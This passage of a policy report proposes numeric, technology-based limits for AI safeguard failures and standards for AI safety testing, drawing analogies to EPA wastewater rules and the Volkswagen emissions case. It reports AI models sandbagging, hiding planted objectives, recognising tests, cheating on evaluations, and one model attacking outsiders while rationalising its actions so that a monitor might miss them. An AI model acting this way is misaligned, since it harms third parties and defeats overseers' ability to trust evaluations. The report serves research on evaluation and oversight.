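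Even a limit of zero detected failures doesn't rule out a substantial failure rate. If 20 skilled teams attack a model and none succeeds, the share of such teams that could succeed may still be as high as 14 percent, at 95 percent confidence. The limit is useful as a minimum standard, but for the worst harms, like a weapon that could kill thousands, the regulator would also need other measures, such as restricting who can use the model's most dangerous abilities.

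### When use grows tenfold

A limit on the failure rate doesn't limit the number of failures. Suppose attackers make 10,000 attempts a month against a model, and then both use of the model and attacks on it grow tenfold. The table compares the calculated rate limit with a cap on the total number of successful attacks that starts out equally strict. All the figures are invented.

| | Attempts per month | Successes allowed under the rate limit | Failure rate allowed under the cap |
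|---|---|---|---|
| Before growth | 10,000 | 107 | 10.7 per 1,000 |
| After growth | 100,000 | 1,070 | 1.07 per 1,000 |

If attempts grow tenfold, the rate limit lets the developer keep the same safeguards while ten times as many attackers succeed, whereas the cap requires it to make its safeguards ten times as effective or turn users away. The cap protects the public better, but it makes the developer responsible for how many people decide to attack its model. It also fails if the market splits among more companies, because ten companies with a cap of 107 each could together allow 1,070 successes. And nobody can count undetected successes, so the regulator would have to estimate them by multiplying the tested failure rate by the number of attempts.

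A reasonable compromise is a limit on the failure rate that tightens on a published schedule as a developer grows. If the allowed rate halved with each tenfold increase in use, failures could grow fivefold instead of tenfold. Harm would still grow, but more slowly, so this limit is adequate only for failures that each do limited damage.

### A handful of developers

EPA based its selenium limit on two plants and its evaporation limits on one, so a small industry doesn't rule out the method. But all four systems in the published comparison came from Anthropic, which also ran the tests. A company whose product becomes the model technology may gain from a limit its rivals struggle to meet.

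A short record also makes the limit uncertain. With five rounds, a 95 percent confidence interval for the variability factor runs from about 1.8 to 9. Even if the average of 4.1 were exactly right, the limit could be anywhere from 7.5 to 37 per 1,000. Excluding a single round can also change the limit substantially. If the regulator discarded the round with 7 failures as unrepresentative, the limit would fall from 10.7 to 6.7, and that round would violate it.

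During the prototype's trial, Sharma and colleagues found a software error that let attackers receive up to 128 more tokens after the filter had flagged an answer. EPA leaves out periods of faulty operation when it derives a limit, but a plant that later has the same fault is still in violation. The same rule would work for AI safeguards, since attackers can exploit a software error as easily as a weak filter.

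A failure rate also doesn't cover traffic that never reaches the filter. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. In a wastewater plant, this would be a bypass. Developers would therefore need to report both the failure rate and how much traffic skips the safeguards.

The best way to fix small samples is to give the regulator power to demand access to every developer's safeguards and run the same rounds on all of them. EPA had to wait years for plants to build records, but an AI regulator could commission 50 rounds in a few months. This would largely solve the problem for automated attacks and remove the developer's control over the data.

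### Attackers who adapt

The lognormal formula ignores the order of the readings. If the five invented rounds came in the order 2, 3, 4, 4, 7, the limit would still be 10.7, but the rise might reflect attackers getting better rather than random variation. A trend fitted to those readings grows by about 32 percent per round. It would reach about 11 failures in the seventh round, putting a developer that had changed nothing in violation.

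Unlike arsenic in a treatment system, people attacking an AI model learn to get past its safeguards. After the first generation of classifiers did well in testing, Cunningham and colleagues found two new kinds of attack that got past them, and redesigned the system in response. In the Fable 5 case, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time. That figure is weak evidence of how well the classifier will block the next technique, and Anthropic considers it "probably impossible" to make any model fully robust.

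A regulator could split each round of testing between a fixed set of old attacks and new ones that developers haven't seen. Comparing results across rounds would show whether safeguards had weakened against the old attacks and whether attackers had improved with the new ones. The regulator would then recalculate the limit from fresh tests of the best current system, perhaps several times a year. This should work against most amateurs, who reuse published methods. It would offer little assurance against a well-funded group that develops an attack in secret, because the limit reflects only attacks testers have thought of.

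The score also depends on how hard the testers try. No bounty hunter found an attack that got the third system in the table to answer all eight questions in detail, but experts outside the bounty program did, using automated tools and a lot of effort. Harmless queries also dilute the failure rate, so Cunningham and colleagues counted queries only from users whom the classifiers refused more than 5 percent of the time.

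If the same testers attack both the model technology and the regulated system with the same budget, differences in tester skill largely cancel out. The regulator can then say with some confidence whether the regulated system is at least as good as the model technology. It can't say how either would fare against better attackers, but a technology-based limit isn't meant to establish that.

### Refused requests as a side effect

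EPA must weigh side effects when it chooses a technology, and for AI safeguards the main one is refusing legitimate requests. Anthropic's early prototype would be rejected for refusing too many of them, no matter how well it stopped attackers.

The average refusal rate over all traffic can be low even when a filter often refuses specialists. If one request in 1,000 concerned advanced biology, a filter could refuse half of those requests and still have an overall refusal rate of 0.05 percent. *BioFirewall* (2026), a study of screening for dangerous genetic designs, tested three Claude models on toxin sequences and harmless ones.

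| Model | Toxin sequences refused | Harmless sequences refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 83% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76% | 7% |

The difference between Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 on toxins is within the margin of error, but Sonnet 5 refused more than five times as many harmless sequences. Opus 4.8 is therefore the better benchmark by the reasoning EPA used in 2020, when it chose the cheaper bioreactor over the slightly more effective one. A regulator that looked only at dangerous requests might choose Sonnet 5 instead.

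Developers already make this trade-off for commercial reasons. When Fable 5 launched in June 2026, its safeguards triggered in fewer than 5 percent of sessions, according to *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (Anthropic, 2026). But *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they blocked almost all biology questions. Users got an answer from a weaker model instead, which made the blocks less disruptive. In August Anthropic rewrote the rules that its classifiers apply, and *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the update cut these blocks by about 85 percent in testing. The company described the change as a reduction in false positives. Outsiders would need the failure rate before and after the update to know whether it also let more dangerous requests through.

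To stop developers from passing the safety test by refusing everything, the regulator would set a second limit on how often a model may refuse a standard set of harmless requests written by working biologists, doctors and security researchers. Developers would have to meet both limits with the same settings. The regulator would still have to decide openly how many refusals of vaccine researchers to accept for each attacker blocked, much as EPA weighs cost against pollution.

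### Separate limits for different models

If a regulator divided AI models into subcategories, as EPA does with plants, it would need at least three: hosted models open to everyone, hosted models for vetted users, and models whose weights anyone can download.

Anthropic already separates the first two. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Mythos has looser safeguards, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invites organizations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research to apply for it. A vetted subcategory would spare legitimate specialists many refusals. But vetting would then be the main control, so the regulator would have to measure how often the wrong people get in, for example by sending test applications under false identities. It would also need strict entry rules, since a looser subcategory attracts applicants,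 as the subcategory for retiring coal units did. With both measures in place, a separate limit for vetted users could work.

Downloadable models are much harder to fit into the method. Filters like Anthropic's can't be the model technology for them, because anyone who runs a copy can leave the filter out. If the regulator looked for the best protection that developers can build into the weights, it might find only refusal training that users can remove. The resulting limit would be very loose, and attackers would move to the models it covered.

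That would also weaken the case for strict limits on hosted models. Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese developer that publishes its models' weights, was among the models that matched Fable 5's results in Anthropic's tests of the Amazon report. If a downloadable model does something freely, blocking a hosted model from doing it inconveniences legitimate users and barely slows attackers. A limit on hosted models is therefore most useful for abilities that downloadable models don't yet have.

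For downloadable models, the best available fix is a pre-release limit on what they can do without their safeguards. This could work, but the regulator would have to base the limit on how much risk is acceptable, because no treatment technology stays in place once someone has downloaded the model.

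## Standards for the safety tests themselves

A limit on safeguard failures means little without a set method for counting them. But AI evaluators revise their methods every few months as models improve and testers find better ways to elicit the models' capabilities, so a test written into law today could miss most of what matters a year from now.

A regulator could prescribe the test by naming the benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks), the amount of elicitation and the protocol. Or it could set a performance standard for testing and allow any evaluation that detects what it should. Wastewater law does some of both, since EPA approves laboratory methods and also sends laboratories samples without telling them the contents.

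### Prescribing the test

The US government's published guidance on AI testing is all voluntary. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US measurement agency NIST, introduced a draft in January 2026 on how to choose benchmarks, run them and report the results. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) wrote the draft, calls the practices preliminary, and expects to write guidelines for other kinds of test.

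A benchmark contains only a sample of the questions an evaluator could ask, so a model's score depends partly on which questions were chosen. In a companion report, NIST ran 22 frontier models on three benchmarks and showed how a statistical model can estimate their accuracy beyond the questions tested, along with the uncertainty of that estimate and the difficulty of each question.

International guidance suggests that a regulator could fairly safely prescribe how a test is scored, but would do harm by prescribing how evaluators elicit a model's answers. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has ten members, including the US, the UK, the EU and Japan. Its *Best Practice* (2026) recommends that evaluators always score different models' answers in the same way, but is more flexible about how they elicit those answers. If the aim is to learn what a model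 can do, using a prompt that suits one model may lead evaluators to badly underestimate another.

The network's document covers only automated tests, mainly of capability. It leaves out tests of agents, tests of how a model tends to behave, and attacks on safeguards. A regulator would most need guidance on such attacks, because a limit on safeguard failures would require testing with them.

Identical test conditions can also affect models unequally. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (2026) measured how often eight models attacked outsiders during simulated hacking exercises. Claude Opus 4.8 reasoned at such length that it reached the million-token limit in 153 of its 200 runs. No other model did so in more than about 1 percent of runs. Opus 4.8's measured attack rate of 8 percent might therefore have been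 higher if the limit had been higher. The institute has also found that raising the cap on the computing an agent may use changes its measured capability and how fast the best models appear to improve.

Results for a single model can differ widely between tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected outsiders in 9 of 43 runs (21 percent) of the institute's original hacking test. In the later simulated exercises, it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 percent of runs. The second figure is higher even though it counts a narrower kind of behavior, perhaps because each exercise began with a summary of failed attempts to solve the task legitimately. Under a legal limit of 30 percent, the model would have passed the first test and failed the second.

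National institutes have tried to reduce such differences by testing together. The UK and US institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 before its release in 2024, and in July 2026 they found that the Chinese model Kimi K3 trailed the leading closed US models at hacking. The international network ran a joint testing exercise on agents in 2025. This work helps institutes agree on methods, but a shared finding can't show how much their results would differ if they tested separately. Chemists measure such differences by sending the same sample to many laboratories and comparing the results, and AI institutes could do the same with a model.

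Prescribing the test would let developers know what to expect and regulators compare results. Schuett and colleagues accept that specific rules are easier to enforce, but warn that they encourage box-ticking. Prescription also gives a lot of power to whoever writes the method. *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* describes how an EPA official recently told the agency to stop using its main program for assessing chemical hazards and to let its policy offices assess them instead. A government could weaken a numerical limit for AI in the same way, without changing the number.

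A regulator can publish a test procedure while keeping the questions secret. In July 2026, NIST began a voluntary program that gives models data they haven't seen and scores every model by the same measures. It starts with image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety, according to Defense One (2026). The program doesn't yet test dangerous abilities, but its design would suit such tests.

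### Giving evaluators a known sample

A performance standard for testing needs cases where someone already knows the right answer, like the spiked water samples that laboratories use. AI researchers make such cases by training a model to have a hidden ability, flaw or goal, then ask evaluators who don't know what it is to find it.

Anthropic ran an early audit of this kind in 2025. Researchers trained a model to exploit errors in a reward model, which scores answers during training, and to conceal this objective. Four teams then investigated the trained model. The three teams with access to its weights and training data found the objective, but the fourth, which could only send it prompts, did not.

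The UK institute made the task harder by adding models that weren't hiding any ability. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) uses "sandbagging" to mean that a model hides its true ability during a test. A red team prepared five models for the main game. Two performed badly unless the prompt contained a password, and the other three performed normally but had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. The referee could use the password to confirm that the hidden ability existed. A sandbagging model had to score at least 10 percentage points higher with the password on at least one task.

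A blue team of three or four people spent 160 person-hours on the five models without being allowed to train them. It classified only one correctly, missing one of the two sandbagging models and wrongly flagging all three of the others. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, it classified two correctly. Random guessing would have got two or three right on average.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human investigators with an AI agent to repeat the audit many times. They planted each of 14 behaviors, such as flattery or a secret preference for Russia's interests, in four models, making 56 models in total. The agent, built on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. An investigation succeeded if any of the agent's 10 final guesses was right.

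| | Anthropic's 2025 audit | UK auditing games, main game | AuditBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted property | Hidden objective | Hidden ability | 14 hidden behaviors |
| Models | 1 | 5 | 56 |
| Investigators | Four human teams | One human team | AI agent |
| Innocent models included | No | Yes, three | No |
| Result | Three teams succeeded | 1 of 5 correct, then 2 of 5 | 35.5% success by ordinary chat, 58.0% with the best tool |

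AuditBench shows that a result can depend heavily on the tester's tools, and that giving an evaluator more access doesn't necessarily produce a better evaluation. The same agent, investigating the same models, succeeded 22.3 percent of the time with the worst tool and 58.0 percent with the best. The worst tool altered the model's internal signals to make it more honest, but the altered models often reported faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on these false reports.

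### How many detections are enough

None of these exercises involved enough cases to certify an evaluator. The arithmetic is the same as for proving that a failure is rare. If an evaluator detects a planted property with probability *p* each time, the lowest rate still reasonably consistent with *n* detections in a row comes from:

*pⁿ* = 0.05, which gives *p* = 0.05^(1/*n*)

Ten detections out of ten show, with 95 percent confidence, only that the true detection rate is above about 74 percent. To show a rate above 95 percent, the evaluator needs 59 detections in a row, or 92 out of 93 if it misses one. Three successes out of four, as in Anthropic's audit, would be consistent with a true rate as low as 25 percent. Taylor and colleagues say that their games offer no statistical guarantees.

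Counting detections isn't enough, because an evaluator that flags every model will never miss one that has a problem. AuditBench has this weakness, since all its models have problems and the agent's nine wrong guesses didn't lower its score. To show that an evaluator wrongly flags fewer than 5 percent of problem-free models, a regulator would need to test it on another 59 models, all problem-free, and see no false alarms. The blue team had 32 person-hours per model before it could train the models. At that rate, 118 models would take about 3,800 hours, or two people's work for a year. A large evaluator could do that once, but not every time its methods change. AI agents could greatly reduce the work.

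The 59 cases must also differ from one another. AuditBench's agent, using ordinary chat, found one behavior (withholding information from users who might harm animals) in 60 of 64 runs. It found another, skepticism about AI regulation, in only 1 of 16 runs, even on the version of the model that was generally easiest to audit. An evaluator could pass an examination of easy cases and still miss every hard one. The regulator would also have to keep making new models, because a human team can't repeat an audit after learning the answer. It couldn't use AuditBench's models for certification either, because they and their training data are public.

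Two evaluators that both pass a blind examination could still differ widely in how often they get past the same safeguard. A numeric limit therefore needs common scoring and a shared reference model on which each evaluator measures its own strength. A sensible standard would prescribe the scoring, effort and reporting, leave the methods of attack and elicitation open, and require evaluators to keep passing blind examinations.

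### Whether planted properties resemble natural ones

A chemist can add to a sample the same arsenic that a power plant discharges, but nobody knows how closely an objective planted in a model resembles one that arises by accident in training.

Planted properties may be too easy to find. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow extra training changes a small and recognizable part of a model, whereas a natural flaw may be spread more widely. The agent's success also depended heavily on how they planted the behavior. Averaged across tools, it succeeded 51.3 percent of the time on the easiest group of models, which had learned their behavior from written descriptions, and 22.2 percent of the time on the hardest group, which had learned it from examples and then had stronger training against confessing. Since results differ this much between two artificial methods, success on either is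 weak evidence that the agent would find flaws that arise naturally.

Planted properties can also be too hard to find. The UK red team trained its models directly to underperform, so the models didn't need to reason about it in writing. A model that decided for itself to hide an ability might leave a written trace. But it might also adapt when testers tried to make it perform, which a password-locked model can't do. Taylor and colleagues don't claim to know which effect is larger.

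Auditors can miss natural flaws even with good access to a model. After several Claude models entered outside organizations' systems during tests, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release auditing had not warned it of misalignment this severe, though its auditors had far better access than most outside evaluators will get. A blind examination with planted flaws can identify bad evaluators, but it can't certify good ones until someone has checked whether success on planted flaws predicts success on natural ones. A regulator could check this with the few models whose developers had privately reported a natural flaw. It could give evaluators such a model before the flaw became public and see who found it.

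### Volkswagen and the test that a product recognizes

Even a competent evaluator can get a false result if the product behaves differently during the test. US regulators tested cars on rollers in a laboratory, following a published pattern of speeds. From 2009, Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognized the test from signs such as steering-wheel position, speed and air pressure. The software ran the pollution controls fully during a test and cut them back on the road. EPA later said the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

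Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference in a 2014 study for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit. They attached portable instruments to three diesel cars and measured emissions in ordinary traffic. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and a Passat 5 to 20 times, although both had passed in the laboratory. A BMW was generally within the limit. For more than a year, Volkswagen blamed technical problems. It admitted the deception in September 2015, when regulators threatened not to approve its next models.

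Accurate laboratory instruments and an exact legal limit did not help, because the cars could detect when regulators were measuring them. A power plant has less opportunity to perform differently during a test, since regulators sample the wastewater it actually discharges.

AI developers could game a test, for example by training a model on the questions. To prevent this, the international network advises evaluators to keep test questions or answers private, and NIST's new program hides its data. But models can also cheat without anyone intending it. In July 2026 UK AISI reported finding models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Cheating can raise or lower a score, so a high score doesn't always show real ability.

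### Evaluation awareness in 2026

Evaluation awareness is the closest AI equivalent of Volkswagen's test-detecting software, but it can arise without an engineer programming it. A model that has learned what safety tests look like may behave better when it recognizes one.

The UK institute's October 2026 study gives some of the most detailed measurements. It followed the July incident in which Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a real developer's project. Models working on long tasks periodically replace their history with a summary. Järviniemi and colleagues took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 clarifications that the developer was a real person unrelated to the test and that the model was on the real internet. They then let the model continue while another AI system simulated the results of its actions.

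The clarifications did not lower Mythos 5's attack rate. Even with 16 of them, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. Yet with only about four, it usually told researchers who asked it separately that attacking would harm a real person and was outside its task. With an explicit instruction not to attack, it attacked in only 3 of 25 runs.

The researchers conclude that Mythos 5 was probably engaging in "motivated reasoning", accepting poor arguments that let it finish the task. One objection is that these targets really were simulated, so a model that saw through the experiment would have been right to ignore the clarifications. The model's separate answers count against this explanation, and so does its poor reasoning. It often argued that the developer must be fake because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers' projects contain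 one.

Question-and-answer tests, which evaluators often use and which are inexpensive, can miss this behavior. A regulator that had only asked Mythos 5 whether the attack was acceptable would have received reassuring answers, but the model went on to attack.

The study's 100 simulated exercises, in which researchers read each model's written reasoning, show a different problem:

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code | Runs in which it stated that its tool results were fabricated |
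|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 89% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Under 10% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Under 10% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Under 10% |

A test can overstate or understate the danger if the model recognizes it as a test. GPT-6 Astra may have attacked more often because it thought nothing was real, which would make its 32 percent rate too high. A model that suspects a test of its own conduct may instead attack less. Mythos 5 raised that suspicion in only 2 percent of runs, while the newer Claude models did so much more often. Their improvement from 60 percent to 1 percent or less might therefore reflect better values, better recognition of tests, or both.

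XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the UK institute explain the improvement differently. Anthropic thinks that changes to its training reduced the biased reasoning, and offers some evidence. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently credit better alignment. Anthropic knows more about its own training and may well be right, but a regulator enforcing a limit couldn't rely on its explanation, because the test alone doesn't show whether a model held back or recognized that it was being tested. Under a hypothetical legal limit of attacks in at most 5 percent of runs, four of the eight models would pass, and the regulator wouldn't know which explanation applied.

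### Unannounced tests

Regulators can buy a car from an ordinary dealer so that the manufacturer can't prepare it specially. They could test a hosted AI model in a similar way, by opening ordinary accounts and mixing their tests with normal traffic. This costs little, and it would stop a developer from giving evaluators a safer version than its customers get.

It is much less effective against a model that recognizes a test from its content. When UK AISI put an open-source agent in a sealed environment, the agent named the institute, identified one of its human operators and reconstructed part of the institute's research history, despite the institute's initial countermeasures. If specialists find it this hard to hide where a test comes from, a regulator should assume that capable models will often recognize a test.

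### Measurement in deployment

Measuring what models do in real work is like putting instruments on a car's tailpipe. A model that behaves well only when it notices a test has less chance to hide this, because most of what it sees really is ordinary work. Models still sometimes mistake real work for a test. According to Järviniemi and colleagues, OpenAI found its models reasoning that they were in a simulation in 0.76 percent of real internal traffic.

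Searching very large sets of records is possible but unreliable. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 records of test runs for signs that a model had reached the internet and attacked someone. It found three incidents but missed a group of runs that contained a fourth. Anthropic then scanned 481 million records, including training and other internal runs, using a simple filter to select 9.2 million for Claude to review. The second search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

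A model can mislead the automated reviewer that checks it. Järviniemi and colleagues note that Anthropic's monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's behavior in one of the four incidents, because the model's reasoning made its actions sound legitimate. Independent reviewers should therefore judge a random sample by what the model did, without first reading its explanation.

Measurement in deployment also comes too late to prevent the worst harms, and it can't reveal an ability that no user has yet asked the model to use. It works best as a check on laboratory results. After the Volkswagen case, European regulators kept the laboratory test for cars and added one on the road, at first allowing up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides because road conditions vary. An AI regulator could likewise accept a somewhat higher failure rate in real use and investigate any model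 whose two results differed by more than a set ratio.

### Access to model internals

Evaluators with access to a model's internal signals can look for deception that doesn't show in its answers, though results so far are mixed. In the UK games, a detector based on these signals correctly flagged one sandbagging model, but double negatives in the models that weren't sandbagging set off false alarms. In AuditBench, tools that read or altered internal signals raised the agent's success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on the easiest group of models, but lowered it by about 4 percentage points on the models trained more strongly against confessing.

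Permission to train the model was more useful. Taylor and colleagues found that training a sandbagging model on a single correct answer to a test question restored its full performance every time. The same training sometimes improved models that weren't sandbagging, so it was a poor way to identify those that were. That matters little for a limit on capability, because the regulator needs to know what a model can do, not whether it was hiding that ability. The main doubt is whether the method would work as well on a model that sandbagged without being deliberately made to.

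Access to the model's full written reasoning may currently be the most valuable kind for tests of conduct. Järviniemi and colleagues call it crucial to understanding the July incident, but warn that such reasoning may not be faithful. Researchers are also trying to suppress a model's awareness that it is being tested. In a 2025 paper that AuditBench cites, Hua and colleagues altered the internal signals of a model trained to behave differently in tests, which made it act as if it were in ordinary use. If this worked reliably on frontier models, a regulator could run each test with and without the alteration to see how much of a good result depended on the model recognizing the test.

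### A ban on behavior specific to tests

US law bans defeat devices in cars and defines them mainly by their effect. A device counts as one if it makes the pollution controls less effective under conditions that drivers can reasonably expect in normal use. There are exceptions, such as for devices that protect the engine from damage.

An AI law could copy part of the Clean Air Act's ban on defeat devices, such as the software Volkswagen used to lower its cars' emissions during tests. It could forbid developers to give evaluators a different model from the one they release, switch on extra safeguards for evaluators' accounts, or train a model to behave differently when it detects a test. These are deliberate acts that leave evidence in code and training data, so inspectors could prove them and the ban would deter them.

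Accidental evaluation awareness is harder to ban. Developers train models on simulated dangerous situations to make them safer, and a model may learn to behave safely only when a situation looks simulated. A strict ban could punish a developer for trying to make its model safe. It would also need an exception for safeguards that rightly become stricter when a request looks like an attack, as many test questions do.

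A better rule for the accidental kind would require developers to measure the difference. Evaluators would run each scenario in two versions, one with obvious signs of a test and one as realistic as they could make it. If, for example, a model misbehaved in 1 percent of the obvious tests and 8 percent of the realistic ones, the regulator would apply the limit to the 8 percent. That figure might still be too low, because the model could have recognized some of the realistic versions as tests too, but the developer would no longer benefit from a model that behaves well only in obvious tests.

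## Who would set, revise and enforce AI limits

EPA's system depends on engineers and statisticians, the power to demand data from dischargers, a duty to review old limits, a statute that names the level of control, and courts that usually accept the agency's technical judgment. No body that oversees AI has all of these. The EU's AI Office comes closest, and the US federal testing center has almost none.

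### What the existing bodies can do

The US center, part of NIST, was called CAISI until autumn 2026. On September 29, President Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The center is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

The US center for AI safety gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). If each specialist cost $300,000 a year, a figure invented for illustration, the whole budget would pay for 33 specialists and leave almost nothing for computing. The center hired a director in April, but he left within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST is now acting director. The center has also stopped publishing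 its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and in August members of Congress began asking why. King points out that the center has no legal authority to regulate.

In June a House committee unanimously approved a bill that would write the center into law and authorize $20 million a year. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called this amount insufficient and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million. He withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much the center would need. He also withdrew a proposal to lift the bill's cap on how many technical experts the center could hire.

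Critics worry about the center's independence too. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report that three senior officials will answer to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. Some people fear that the White House will soften the center's findings to please the industry, while others think the move could bring the center influence and money. EPA also answers to the president, and its choice of model technology for scrubber wastewater changed between administrations. But EPA has to publish its evidence and defend it in court. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that in August the White House announced a framework for evaluating frontier AI capabilities but chose not to release it. Outsiders can't check an unpublished framework to see whether officials hold every company to the same test.

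Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission, through its AI Office, can demand documents, test a model itself and order its developer to restrict or withdraw it. It can also fine the developer up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission said in 2025 that the office had more than 125 staff, though their work covers much more than frontier models. EU judges generally overturn the Commission's complex technical assessments only for a manifest error.

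| What EPA has | CAISSI | EU AI Office | State agencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level of control named in the statute | None | "State of the art" for testing, "adequate" for security | None |
| Power to demand data | None; developers cooperate voluntarily | Yes, including access to models | Mainly the reports that each law requires |
| Technical staff and money | $10 million a year | Over 125 staff in 2025, for all its work | New York charges developers for its costs |
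| Duty to review limits | None | Encourages updates to the code of practice, with no fixed deadline | California reviews its definitions yearly |
| Power to set a numeric limit | None | Indirect, through the code, standards and enforcement | None |

A lack of money is probably the easiest gap to close. Carpenter and Ezell note that US government agencies employed over 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, so governments can pay for close supervision when they want it. Legal authority is harder to get, because only a legislature can grant it.

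### What judges would decide after *Loper Bright*

Under *Chevron*, a 1984 Supreme Court decision about an EPA air rule, US courts accepted an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute it administered if that reading was reasonable. The Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) and told judges to find the best reading themselves.

The case concerned a fisheries law that let the government require observers on herring boats. The agency had read the law as also letting the government make the boats' owners pay for the observers. An AI law that requires outside testing should therefore say who pays.

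*Loper Bright* left agencies some discretion. Congress can still delegate a decision to an agency, either expressly or with words like "appropriate". In those cases judges check that the agency stayed within the delegation and reasoned sensibly. Courts also still defer to agencies' findings of fact. Suppose Congress told an agency to limit safeguard failures to what the "best available" system achieves. Three disputes would probably come out differently:

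- A developer says the agency miscounted failures in its tests. This is a question of fact, and the agency would have the advantage.
- A developer says that a filter only one company owns isn't "available". This is a question about what the statute means, so the judge would decide it.
- A developer says the agency gave too little weight to wrongly refused requests. The answer depends on how much discretion Congress delegated. The Clean Water Act lists the factors for BAT and adds any others that EPA's administrator "deems appropriate", which is the kind of wording that still protects an agency.

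*Loper Bright* is therefore a reason to draft the statute carefully, but a weak reason to abandon the method. The Supreme Court upheld EPA's national limits in 1977 and sided with the agency on affordability in 1980, before *Chevron* was decided, and EPA lost the Fifth Circuit case over settling ponds in 2019, while *Chevron* was still in force. An AI statute could specify whether one company's system, or a pilot project, is enough to make a technology "available", and let the agency weigh costs.

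An agency that acted without a new statute would face much greater legal risk. EPA had read the Clean Air Act phrase "best system of emission reduction" to cover shifting electricity production from coal to cleaner sources. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that a decision of such economic importance needed clear authorization from Congress. A regulator that claimed power over frontier models under a general consumer-protection law would risk the same ruling.

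### Rules that take years and models that take months

EPA ordered power companies to hand over test data in January 2018 and issued the resulting rule in 2020, more than two and a half years later. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 and had reached version 5.2 by the start of December. At that pace, one company could release about a dozen versions while an agency wrote one rule. Ball (2025) notes in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that developers also change individual versions, updating a model's weights almost weekly.

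Public comment accounts for little of the delay; EPA allowed only 30 days for it on its 2026 leachate proposal. The agency spends most of the time collecting and analyzing data and preparing for lawsuits. An AI regulator could collect test data much faster, so it might put the test, the formula and the schedule into a regulation and then publish a new limit every quarter. Courts would review the formula once. The maximum penalties under the Clean Water Act already rise with inflation in roughly this way. But EPA's calculations involve many judgments, such as which readings to exclude, and each judgment left to officials gives a developer something to challenge.

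#### Limits that tighten automatically

A simpler rule, lowering the limit automatically whenever a better performer appears, would punish developers for bad luck. Suppose, hypothetically, that five developers' safeguards all have a true failure rate of 4 per 1,000 attacks, and the regulator sets the limit at the best result in each round of 1,000 attacks. By chance alone, the lowest of the five counts would average about 1.9 failures. If the limit could only fall, it would average about 0.8 after four rounds. Each developer would then exceed the limit in about nine rounds in ten, even though its safeguards had not changed.

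The regulator can avoid most of this by tightening the limit only after the better system repeats its result in a new, larger round. Japan's Top Runner program, which has set energy-efficiency targets since 1999, also starts from the best product on the market, but officials set each target and give manufacturers several years to reach it. ARI's blueprint also leaves the decision to the regulator, and a developer that demonstrates stronger measures can prompt a higher minimum in the next review.

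ARI's rule that safety margins never fall is harder to apply to a failure rate. If attackers improve, the best available safeguard may fail 6 times per 1,000 this quarter, up from 4 last quarter. Keeping the limit at 4 would then require a rate nobody can achieve. The one-way rule makes more sense as a requirement that each developer always do at least as well as the current best system against the same attacks.

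#### Expiry dates

ARI's whole scheme would expire nine years after enactment unless Congress renewed it. That would force a review, but opponents could end all the limits just by delaying renewal past the deadline.

Giving each numeric limit an expiry date would work better, provided that a late revision disadvantaged whoever could delay it. Wastewater permits expire after five years, but the old terms generally stay in force if the plant applied for renewal on time, so an overworked agency can put off revising them. When an AI limit expires, a stricter one could instead take effect, such as the best confirmed result from the latest tests, which would give developers a reason to help the regulator finish the revision.

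For dangers that appear between reviews, ARI proposes emergency orders that lapse after 72 hours unless the government asks a court to extend them. The court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. This is a sensible safeguard, and much better than stopping releases based on unpublished criteria.

#### Standards written by technical bodies

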